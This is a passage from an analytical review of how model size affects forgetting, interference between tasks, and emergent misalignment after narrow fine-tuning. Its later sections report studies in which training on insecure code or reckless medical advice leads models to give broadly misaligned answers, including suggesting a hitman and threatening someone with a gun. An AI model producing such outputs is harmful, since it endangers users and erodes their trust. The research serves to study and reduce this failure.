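They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4. Suppose the network starts with a probability of 0.4 on "4", 0.1 on "8" and 0.5 on "9". It could become perfectly accurate by putting everything on "8", or by dropping "9" and scaling up the rest to 0.8 and 0.2. With q for the old probabilities and p for the new, the divergence Σ p ln(p/q) is

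$$1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.1}=2.30\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.69$$

Both solutions are always right, but the second changes the network much less. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with labels chosen to minimize this divergence, the network forgot less about clothing than it did with RL. When they fine-tuned a network on the outputs of one already trained with RL, it matched the RL-trained network. Forgetting depended on what the network learned to output, whichever method trained it.

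This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and forgetting changed with them, but they could do this only in the small network. For language models, the only evidence is a statistical fit between KL divergence and forgetting, which left 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates of the divergence and of accuracy. KL divergence therefore looks like a useful warning sign in language models, but it can't yet predict exactly how much a model will forget in a particular training run.

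It also suggests one way in which size could help. If a model already answers correctly with probability p, the smallest divergence that makes it always correct is ln(1/p), reached by scaling up the probabilities of its correct answers in proportion. This is 1.61 for a model that starts at 20 per cent and 0.22 for one that starts at 80 per cent. A larger model that starts with higher accuracy therefore needs to diverge less. The fit used a single 3-billion-parameter model, so it does not show whether equal divergence does equal damage in models of different sizes.

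The advantage of RL is hard to find among published models. Harmon and colleagues saw such similar forgetting from the two methods that they analysed them together. At 32 billion parameters, QwQ, whose training included RL, lost 5.4 points, while a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 system lost 6.0 from the same starting point. At 7 billion, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which also went through RL, lost 21.4 points against 8.7 for its DeepSeek counterpart, mainly because it did not follow the answer format and sometimes produced stray text in other languages. These results show that including RL in training does not always prevent forgetting, but they do not refute an experiment that matched accuracy on the new task, because the models differ in their data and in the length and stages of their training.

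### When larger models forget less

Larger models forget less under fairly specific conditions. The larger model needs broad pretraining and spare capacity afterwards. Without pretraining, size did not reduce forgetting in the ResNets, and a large model pretrained nearly to capacity could lose its advantage over a small one with more spare capacity. Both models should also learn the same material to the same level, at learning rates that favour neither. A larger model that has to learn far more new data, or that learns it more thoroughly, may well forget more.

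Forgetting has to be measured as a share of what each model knew, after removing lucky guesses and format failures. By that measure, the BLOOMZ results no longer show that larger models forget more, and in the Qwen2.5 results forgetting declines fairly regularly from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The claim that larger models forget less is safest within one model family, because Llama and Qwen models behaved so differently on the same translation data. Even within a family, it describes an average over many abilities, and larger models can forget more of a particular one, as they did on the "knowledge" questions. Leading models are more than thirty times larger than the largest in these comparisons, so applying the claim to them is an extrapolation.

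## Interference between tasks as models grow

Tests of forgetting compare a model before and after training, so they don't show how updates for one task damage another during training. Huang and colleagues studied this interference in pretraining, where a model sees many tasks mixed together, some of them only rarely. They wanted to know why large models learn rare tasks that small models never learn.

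The scaling formula for pretraining loss suggests that large models don't just learn faster than small ones. If they did, a small model would catch up given enough data. In the formula, unlimited data removes the term B/D^β but leaves A/N^α, so a small enough model can never reach the loss that a large one reaches with limited data. Huang and colleagues note that the formula may not hold at such extremes. They use it only as motivation, and look for the cause of the large models' advantage in much simpler networks.

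### Which features a network learns

These networks learn a mixture of regression tasks. Each input is a list of random numbers, and each task is to compute certain weighted sums of them, called the task's *features*. The features of different tasks are orthogonal, so the tasks have nothing in common. A shared encoder compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task computes an answer from them. N is the network's *width*, and the network has room for N features.

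A feature of strength λ adds λ to its task's error until the network learns it. Multiplying the strength by the task's frequency π gives the feature's *utility*, the amount by which learning it lowers the average loss:

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

for feature j of task k. Huang and colleagues prove that a network of width N reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

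Suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the training data and has four features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. A rare task makes up the other 8 per cent and has one feature of strength 1.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.920 | learned | learned |
| Common, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.230 | learned | learned |
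| Common, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.102 | learned | learned |
| Rare | 0.08 × 1 | 0.080 | left out | learned |
| Common, fourth | 0.92 × 1/16 | 0.058 | left out | left out |

The network of width 3 would easily learn the rare feature if trained on the rare task alone. In the mixture, learning it would mean giving up the common task's third feature, which would raise the average loss from 0.138 to 0.160. At width 4, the network learns the rare feature before the common task's fourth feature. Increasing the rare task's share of the data can substitute for increasing the width. If that share were 11 per cent, the rare feature's utility would be 0.11, the utility of the common task's third feature would drop to 0.099, and a network of width 3 would learn the rare feature.

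Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and the loss on each task closely matched the ranking's predictions. In the simplest version, with one feature per task, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most frequent tasks. When tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, because a strong feature of a rare task could outrank a weak feature of a more common one. Even when the researchers extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks did no better than a constant guess on the tasks they had no room for.

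### Why common tasks stop overwriting rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. It does not explain how a network learns a task that it sees only occasionally, with thousands of updates for other tasks in between. For that, Huang and colleagues put a limit on how strongly the common tasks can change the encoder:

$$\|G_F\|\;\le\;2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F}$$

G_F is the combined gradient of the common tasks, and the bars denote its length. μ₁ is the highest utility among their features. δ_F is the *residual*, the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet learned. The largest possible update shrinks as the residual shrinks.

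In the example, μ₁ is 0.92. If all of a network's width is used for the common task, the residual is 0.390 at width 1, 0.160 at width 2, 0.058 at width 3 and zero at width 4. Over the same widths, the limit on the gradient falls from 1.20 to 0.77, 0.46 and then zero. Training on the common task can therefore reach a point where it barely changes a wide network any further.

The actual gradient can be well below this limit. At the best solution for the common tasks it is zero at any width, because every small change to the encoder leaves their loss the same to first order. What matters is what happens when an update for the rare task pushes the network slightly away from that solution. Suppose the update rotates one neuron by an angle θ from a common feature of utility μ towards the rare feature. The average loss then changes by

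$$\Delta L=(\mu-\pi_r\lambda_r)\,\sin^2\theta$$

where π_r λ_r is the utility of the rare feature. At width 3, the weakest common feature the network holds has a utility of 0.102, so the bracket is 0.102 − 0.080 = 0.022. The loss rises, and training rotates the neuron back. At width 4 the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.058. The bracket is then −0.022, and training continues the rotation until the rare feature has taken over the neuron. The common task gets slightly worse as a result. Only at width 5 do both tasks fit completely.

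How fast the rare signal fades depends on what the neuron is otherwise used for. Huang and colleagues work out the case of a single neuron shared by two tasks, each with one feature of strength 1. When θ is small, each step on the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so after G such steps

$$\theta_G\approx e^{-2\eta G}\,\theta_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82 per cent of the rare signal remains after 10 common steps, 13 per cent after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. If the common feature has a strength of 1/16, 88 per cent remains after 100 steps, because reusing the neuron for the common task would improve performance on it only slightly. If the neuron is of no use to any common task, the signal is not erased. Huang and colleagues simulated a common task with 90 per cent of the data and a rare one with 10 per cent. When there was only one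 neuron, it learned the common task, but when there were two, each specialized in a different task.

### Withholding the rare task

To test retention directly, Huang and colleagues removed the rarest task from training for a fixed number of steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. This changed the spacing of the examples but kept the task's overall frequency at about 6 in 10,000. With batches of 512 examples, a 64-step gap puts about 20 rare examples into one batch, and a 1,280-step gap puts in nearly 400. The researchers tried six gaps in this range on networks with widths from 32 to 256.

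When batches of the rare task were furthest apart, narrow networks learned something from each batch and then lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks kept part of each gain and built on it. Longer gaps between batches reduced how much networks of every width had learned about the rare task by the end of training, but the decline was much steeper in the narrow ones. The gap hardly affected how well the networks learned the common tasks.

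Spacing out the examples also changes how many updates contain the rare task. A network trained with the longest gap gets one such update for every 20 that a network with the shortest gap gets, and the optimizer limits how far a single update can move the network. Some of the harm from long gaps could therefore come from this limit rather than from the signal fading between batches. But the limit applies at every width, so it cannot easily explain why wide networks kept the signal and narrow ones lost it. A large model's better retention might also preserve traces of behaviour that nobody meant to train.

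### Pretraining language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. They pretrained models of five sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with an artificial task mixed in. The labels are approximate, and the 4M model has 7 million parameters.

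The researchers chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict a third token that indicates whether the first value is lower than the second. In the modular addition task, it must predict the token whose value is the sum of the two, dropping any hundreds. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the hidden values and the rule.

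Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models did much better on the rarer tasks, including on held-out examples. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that almost all successful runs involved larger models and higher frequencies, so size alone was not enough. In modular addition, only the larger models went from memorizing examples to applying the rule, and only when the task was frequent enough.

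No single model size separated success from failure. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were about equally good at the comparison task. The larger models only reached a given level sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, as their loss on the task levelled off while their predictions of ordinary text continued to improve. Models also did worse when they saw 100 examples every 100 batches than when they saw one in every batch.

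All the models trained on the same text, so at 210 billion tokens the smallest would have had about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 45. The runs therefore can't show how a large model would behave near the limit of what it can store.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a similar threshold with a different kind of material. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models below a certain size remembered almost none of the biographies, while models just above it remembered most of them. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model ten times larger could learn biographies about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar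 relationship between model size and frequency for real facts in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate frequency.

In their explanation, they also rank material by how much it lowers the loss per unit of capacity. This led them to randomly discard half of the biographies from the training data of a 410-million-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 37 per cent because each remaining biography appeared more often. This supports the idea that common material crowds out rare material in small models. But their theory describes only the best use of limited capacity, so it does not show that interference between updates keeps the rare material out.

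Huang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of interference between tasks by measuring gradients in the 20M, 300M and 1B models. They inserted 100 examples of a comparison task every 100 batches and examined the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on that task. They took the gradient over all 10,000 examples as the direction that best improves the task, then measured its cosine similarity with the gradient from the ordinary text in each batch. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model. On batches that contained the task, the full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 with the task direction in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, this similarity varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the task was present.

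These figures show that ordinary text disturbs the task less in the larger model, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the theory is that updates for common tasks get smaller and cosine similarity ignores size. The small model's average of 0.10 is also positive, so ordinary text pushed it slightly towards the task on average, and the harm would have to come from fluctuations around that average.

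Geometry may explain some of the reduction in those fluctuations. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, and each neuron in the 1B model has about eleven times as many inputs as one in the 20M model. For an equal number of neurons, chance alone would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of about 3.3, compared with the 4.5 that Huang and colleagues observed. This would still be a benefit of size, but it would not depend on the model having mastered the common tasks. The measurements also stop at 1 billion parameters and cover only selected neurons, so they provide little evidence about interference throughout a leading model.

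### From pretraining to narrow training

In pretraining, common tasks keep appearing in the data, so if an update for a rare task worsens performance on one of them, later updates repair the damage. Narrow training removes this protection because the old tasks no longer appear.

In the worked example, suppose the network of width 3, which has learned the common task's first three features, is now trained on the rare task alone. The utility of every common feature is now zero, so training favors replacing any of them with a rare-task feature. When the network was trained on the mixture, a new feature could displace only the weakest existing one. Now, the feature that is displaced depends on which neurons happened to respond to the rare task at the start. Losing the common task's third feature raises the error on that task from 0.06 to 0.17, while losing the first raises it to 1.06. A wider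 network may have a neuron that no old task uses, and could learn the new feature there without displacing an old one. Width can therefore still protect old abilities, but only by providing spare neurons, because training on the rare task alone does not restore lost features.

Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter language model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When training also replayed examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it forgot nothing. In Huang and colleagues' terms, replay makes the frequency of the old tasks positive again. The model had enough capacity for all four tasks, and forgot the first three without replay because later training didn't include them.

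RL on a narrow subject is a harder case, because the training problems keep returning and interference can still grow with size. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose, but as training went on, updates for some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. In the main experiment, the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting level after about 300 steps. This measure detects losses that barely change average accuracy. For example, if a model's success rate on a hard problem drops from 1 to 0.1 per cent, its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts falls from 92 to 23 per cent.

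The interference was more severe in the 7-billion-parameter model. Given many attempts, the trained 7-billion-parameter model could even do worse than the trained 1.5-billion-parameter one. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because rare tasks provide different training signals in the two settings. Every pretraining example of a rare task includes the right answer, whereas in RL a problem helps the model only when the model happens to solve it. Once a correct solution has become very unlikely, the model rarely produces one that RL can reward and make likely again.

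Nguyen and colleagues compared only two model sizes, and they measured interference using solutions written by the original model. Those solutions become less likely whenever training replaces one correct method with another. This did happen, as the models almost completely stopped writing code to solve problems and reasoned in words instead. The number of solvable problems also fell, so some of the loss was real, but the larger model's greater interference may be partly due to its changing methods more completely.

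Fine-tuning experiments do not consistently show less interference in larger models either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on differently worded versions of the same prompts, and found that the gradients for different wordings conflicted to a similar degree in both. The 8-billion-parameter model used LoRA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The gradients also agreed much more than they conflicted, as expected when the underlying task is the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 in the smaller model.

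Huang and colleagues' simple networks include no related prompts like these, because their tasks are orthogonal by construction. When tasks share no features, one can affect another only by competing with it for neurons, so widening the network always reduces side effects. Extra width does not remove side effects that pass through shared features. In pretrained image classifiers, overlap between classes fell with size but stayed well above zero.

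## Emergent misalignment in small and large models

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied side effect that seems to spread through shared features. If larger models apply narrow lessons more widely, it should be more common in them, and several studies have found that it is. The evidence that it becomes more common with size is stronger than the evidence that models below a certain size are safe from it.

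### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. For instance, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests.

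The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to code. They covered what the model would wish for, its philosophical thoughts about AI, what it would do as ruler of the world, a dinner party, gender roles, making money quickly, boredom, and a user who has had enough of her husband. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. One of these answers suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband.

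Three control groups of models helped isolate the cause. One trained on secure answers to the same coding requests. Another trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class. A third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the same way, so neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code alone explains the effect.

The 20 per cent figure also depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5 per cent of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code. The effect is real, but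 its size varies too much between studies for their percentages to be comparable.

### Larger and smaller OpenAI models

A supplementary note to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* argues that emergent misalignment becomes stronger as models become larger and more capable. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time and showed more emergent misalignment than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini showed almost none, and GPT-3.5 showed very little.

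The note also cites three groups' work on open models. Edward Turner and colleagues tested chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found that misalignment increased with size. The Gemma models did not follow this trend, an exception included in the main article but not in the note. The two other groups found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B.

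OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 or its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. A "mini" model is presumably smaller than the full model of the same generation, but GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o and not necessarily larger. The models also differ in training data and in how OpenAI trained them to follow instructions.

The models may also have learned the insecure code at different rates. Users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service choose a multiple of a default learning rate (Costa and Vicente, 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*), and the default could vary between models.

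The low rates in weaker models also depend on how the researchers asked the questions. When Betley and colleagues required answers in Python code, misalignment increased in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had previously shown none. Those models had learned the harmful behaviour but showed it only when the answer resembled the training examples. This is consistent with narrow training generalising less in weaker models, but it also means that a rate near zero does not show that the training had no effect outside its task.

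### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein's study covers a much wider range of known sizes. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated this for the open models with a second random seed, which changes the randomness in training. They trained each open model with rank-32 LoRA on 5,400 examples for about 40 steps.

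The researchers had each model complete 240 sentences instead of answering questions, with 30 sentences for each of eight themes such as deception, power-seeking and discrimination. This format also works for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. One prompt began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it had the speaker threaten the person with a gun. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10, with 10 the most aligned.

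The gap in the table below is the average score after training on secure code minus the average score after training on insecure code. A positive gap means insecure code did more harm. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap (p < 0.05). GPT-4o has only one published figure.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
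| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | – | – | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8B | 0.07 | missing | 0.07 |
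| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant positive gap with both seeds. Three more open models had a significant positive gap with just one seed. The paper lists six models as never affected in its text but seven in its summary table. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which has no result for the second seed.

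Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of r = 0.67 between size and the average gap (p = 0.012). When they also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, size correlated more strongly with misalignment (r = 0.90).

### What the correlation depends on

The averages in the table give a correlation of r = 0.79 for code, a stronger trend than the paper reports. The gap of 2.38 for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the model's scores on the same benchmark as 90.4 and 77.0 out of 100, equivalent to a gap of 1.34. Using the smaller gap raises the correlation slightly, so neither discrepancy removes the trend.

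A few very large models strongly influence the result. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation is only 0.32, which would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time with so few models. The four largest models are not independent, since the two DeepSeek models share their pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be responsible for the correlation, or that it could reflect differences between model families.

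The correlation also depends on how size is defined. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, and the study uses their total parameters because the whole network may affect what fine-tuning does. But DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, whereas the dense Llama-3.1-70B uses all 70 billion. Among the 12 open models, the correlation with the average gap is about 0.83 for total parameters and about 0.4 for active ones. Total size could still be the right measure if spare experts give a model more room to represent general features, but the data can't rule out some other peculiarity of the large mixture-of-experts models.

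One such peculiarity could be that any fine-tuning damages the model. Costa and Vicente trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same kinds of secure and insecure code, using smaller batches. Its coherence, measured out of 100, fell from 96 to 28 after secure training and to 7 after insecure training, and the model answered most ordinary questions with code. They excluded it from their main analysis because the control, trained on secure code, had broken almost as badly as the model trained on insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, coherence fell from 99 to 46 after secure training and to 51 after insecure training. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are the two open models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned.

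This does not make their results an artefact, because they measured the gap against a secure control and DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was large with both seeds. However, 22 per cent of the secure-trained DeepSeek model's completions were themselves misaligned in one of their tests. Costa and Vicente also found that insecure code lowered alignment by 21 to 52 points more than secure code did, on a 100-point scale, in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. Large models are clearly susceptible, but the exact value of the largest data point is not very reliable.

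Learning rates are harder to rule out as an explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate by standard scaling rules, so the rate varied with size. In GPT-4o, reducing the rate to 3 per cent of the default shrank the gap from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task. That change, within a single model, is larger than most of the differences between models in the table. As with forgetting, a fair comparison needs runs that have learned the task equally well.

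Some of the measurements are noisy. The average gap of −0.97 in GPT-OSS-20B suggests that secure code did more harm than insecure code, but neither of the model's two results was statistically significant. By contrast, a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was highly significant. The analysis excludes completions that consist of code, so some models may have had few usable answers left. The apparent reversal in GPT-OSS-20B is therefore weak evidence against a size trend, just as the gap of 1.34 in the DeepSeek base model is weak evidence for one.

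### A threshold at 200 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent emergent misalignment requires more than about 200 billion parameters, but that threshold depends heavily on how they classify the results. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B, but it doesn't count as consistently affected because the p-value for its first seed was 0.051 and the cut-off was 0.05. If that p-value had been slightly lower, the smallest consistently affected model would have had 70 billion parameters. The DeepSeek base model, with 671 billion parameters, also didn't count as consistently affected.

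The experiment also could not locate a threshold precisely, because none of its open models had between 120 and 235 billion parameters and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

Other experiments with insecure code have found the effect in smaller models. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialized in programming, with five random seeds. It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions more often after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but still less than 10 per cent of the time. The base version also showed misalignment when the researchers placed the questions inside a programming task. A general model of the same size might not respond as strongly to flawed code, so the model's specialization may partly compensate for its smaller size.

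Changing the training data removes the threshold. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open models, including the one with 4 billion parameters. They also cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The number of parameters therefore cannot by itself determine whether a model becomes misaligned.

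Some of the difference between the two datasets may come from the test. Several of its themes concern harm and human safety, which are close to dangerous medical advice. A model could lose points by applying what it learned from the medical data to a nearby subject, and larger models could lose more because they had learned it better. The correlation of 0.90 may therefore overstate how much more widely the larger models generalized.

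But after medical training, larger models also tended to lose more accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (r = 0.72). The test covers many subjects besides health, so overlap with the training data is a less convincing explanation. Together, the results fit a gradual increase with size under some training conditions better than a sharp boundary, though the Gemma models in Turner and colleagues' study did not follow this trend.

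### Models that started out more aligned

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning lost more points during insecure training. The correlation between the initial score and the change was −0.60 (p = 0.002), and it did not change after they controlled for size. They suggest that emergent misalignment reduces a model's existing alignment, so better-aligned models can lose more.

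Part of this correlation is to be expected from arithmetic. The change is the final score minus the initial score, so a high initial score makes a large fall more likely even if the two scores are unrelated. If X is the initial score, Y an unrelated final score, and σ_X and σ_Y their standard deviations, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(X,\,Y-X)=-\frac{\sigma_X}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2}}$$

This gives −0.71 if initial and final scores are equally spread out, and −0.45 if the final scores are twice as spread out. A correlation of −0.60 therefore need not mean that better-aligned models are more vulnerable. The p-value is also smaller than it should be. It is consistent with a sample size of about 24, roughly the number of training runs, but two runs that start from the same model do not provide independent evidence about initial alignment.

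Schreiber and Goldstein also ran a more informative test, in which initial alignment did not predict the gap between training on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They conclude that better-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a similar amount of harm to each model.

Experiments that compare versions of a single model also count against the idea that strongly aligned models become more misaligned after narrow training. OpenAI used RL to train its reasoning model o3-mini to give wrong answers in a narrow domain. A version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became more misaligned than the safety-trained version. When Betley and colleagues tested Qwen models within a programming task, the base model also gave more misaligned answers than the instruction-trained one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's table, the base model had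 the larger gap in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen pair, but the instruction-trained model had the larger gap in the DeepSeek pair. Safety training can evidently change a model's susceptibility without any change in size, but it does not always increase it.

### Stopping training early

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned the narrow task, developers could avoid it by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps. For each of the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, they looked for the latest copy whose gap was not yet significant. They measured how much of the task it had learned as

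$$\text{task progress}=\frac{C_{\text{initial}}-C_{\text{current}}}{C_{\text{initial}}-C_{\text{final}}}\times 100$$

where C is a score for the security of the code that the model writes. If the score starts at 90 and ends at 10, a copy that scores 18 has completed 90 per cent of the task.

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a safe copy of the model had learned at least 90 per cent, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 per cent. With its first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 per cent after 8 of the 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore think that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and that developers can usually prevent it.

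The researchers' definition of a safe copy is generous, because a gap that is not statistically significant can still be large. The DeepSeek base model finished its first run with a gap of 1.34 and counted as unaffected. Some models that look safe in ordinary tests may also still give misaligned answers under other prompts. When Qwen3-235B was told to be evil, to be malicious or to write insecure code, the early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained copy and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure-trained copy. Early stopping had removed the behaviour from ordinary tests but left much of the underlying change in place. It worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the early-stopped copy gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time when told to be evil, compared with 74 per cent for the fully trained copy and 36 per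 cent for the secure-trained one.

Early stopping also failed for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39 per cent of the progress, and no model reached 90 per cent without it. This average is not directly comparable with the one for code, because it measures progress by the fall in training loss instead of by a task score. But misalignment also appeared after fewer steps in the medical runs. Their last safe copies came from steps 1 to 4, compared with steps 8 to 36 in the code runs, and one medical run had no safe copy.

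Betley and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that early stopping is unlikely to be a simple solution. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effects of secure and insecure training began to diverge after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task kept improving.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for runs that had learned the data equally well but remained better aligned. The differences they found shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so no schedule clearly reduced misalignment without also reducing how well the model learned the data.

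These findings are easier to reconcile if task performance and training loss measure different things. A model may already write insecure code almost every time while its loss keeps falling, because it is still learning to reproduce the examples more exactly. Developers who need only the skill can stop training at that point. Stopping early offers less protection if they need the model to match the data closely, or if the data cover a subject close to the harmful behaviour.

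### Breadth at a fixed size

Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation concerns the severity of misalignment averaged over 240 prompts, not its breadth. The distinction matters because the alignment benchmark alone would have missed the effect on the small models. Training on insecure code significantly reduced truthfulness on TruthfulQA in 13 runs, including runs of both 8-billion-parameter Llamas, but significantly reduced alignment scores in only 7. Of the 15 runs with either problem, only 5 had both.

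Side effects were also uneven within a single large model. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code lowered accuracy on a deception test by 23 percentage points relative to a control trained on secure code, but lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by only 1 point. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the score by 12 points compared with the original model, while the control's score rose by 7.5, leaving a gap of 19.5 points.

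The breadth of side effects can also change during training. *Emergent Misalignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every saved checkpoint of fine-tuning on medical data and found that hallucination rose early and malicious behaviour later. Researchers who stopped at an early checkpoint would have found narrower side effects in the same model.

Small details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When answer lengths were matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

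The breadth of side effects depends on more than model size. Larger models may be more likely to generalize a given lesson, but the data, the learning rate and the length of training can all change how far it spreads. Chance also has an effect, since changing only the random seed moved Llama-3.1-70B's gap by 1.07 points, almost as much as the 1.12-point difference between Qwen3-235B and a model with 4 billion parameters.

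## Comparisons that find no effect of size

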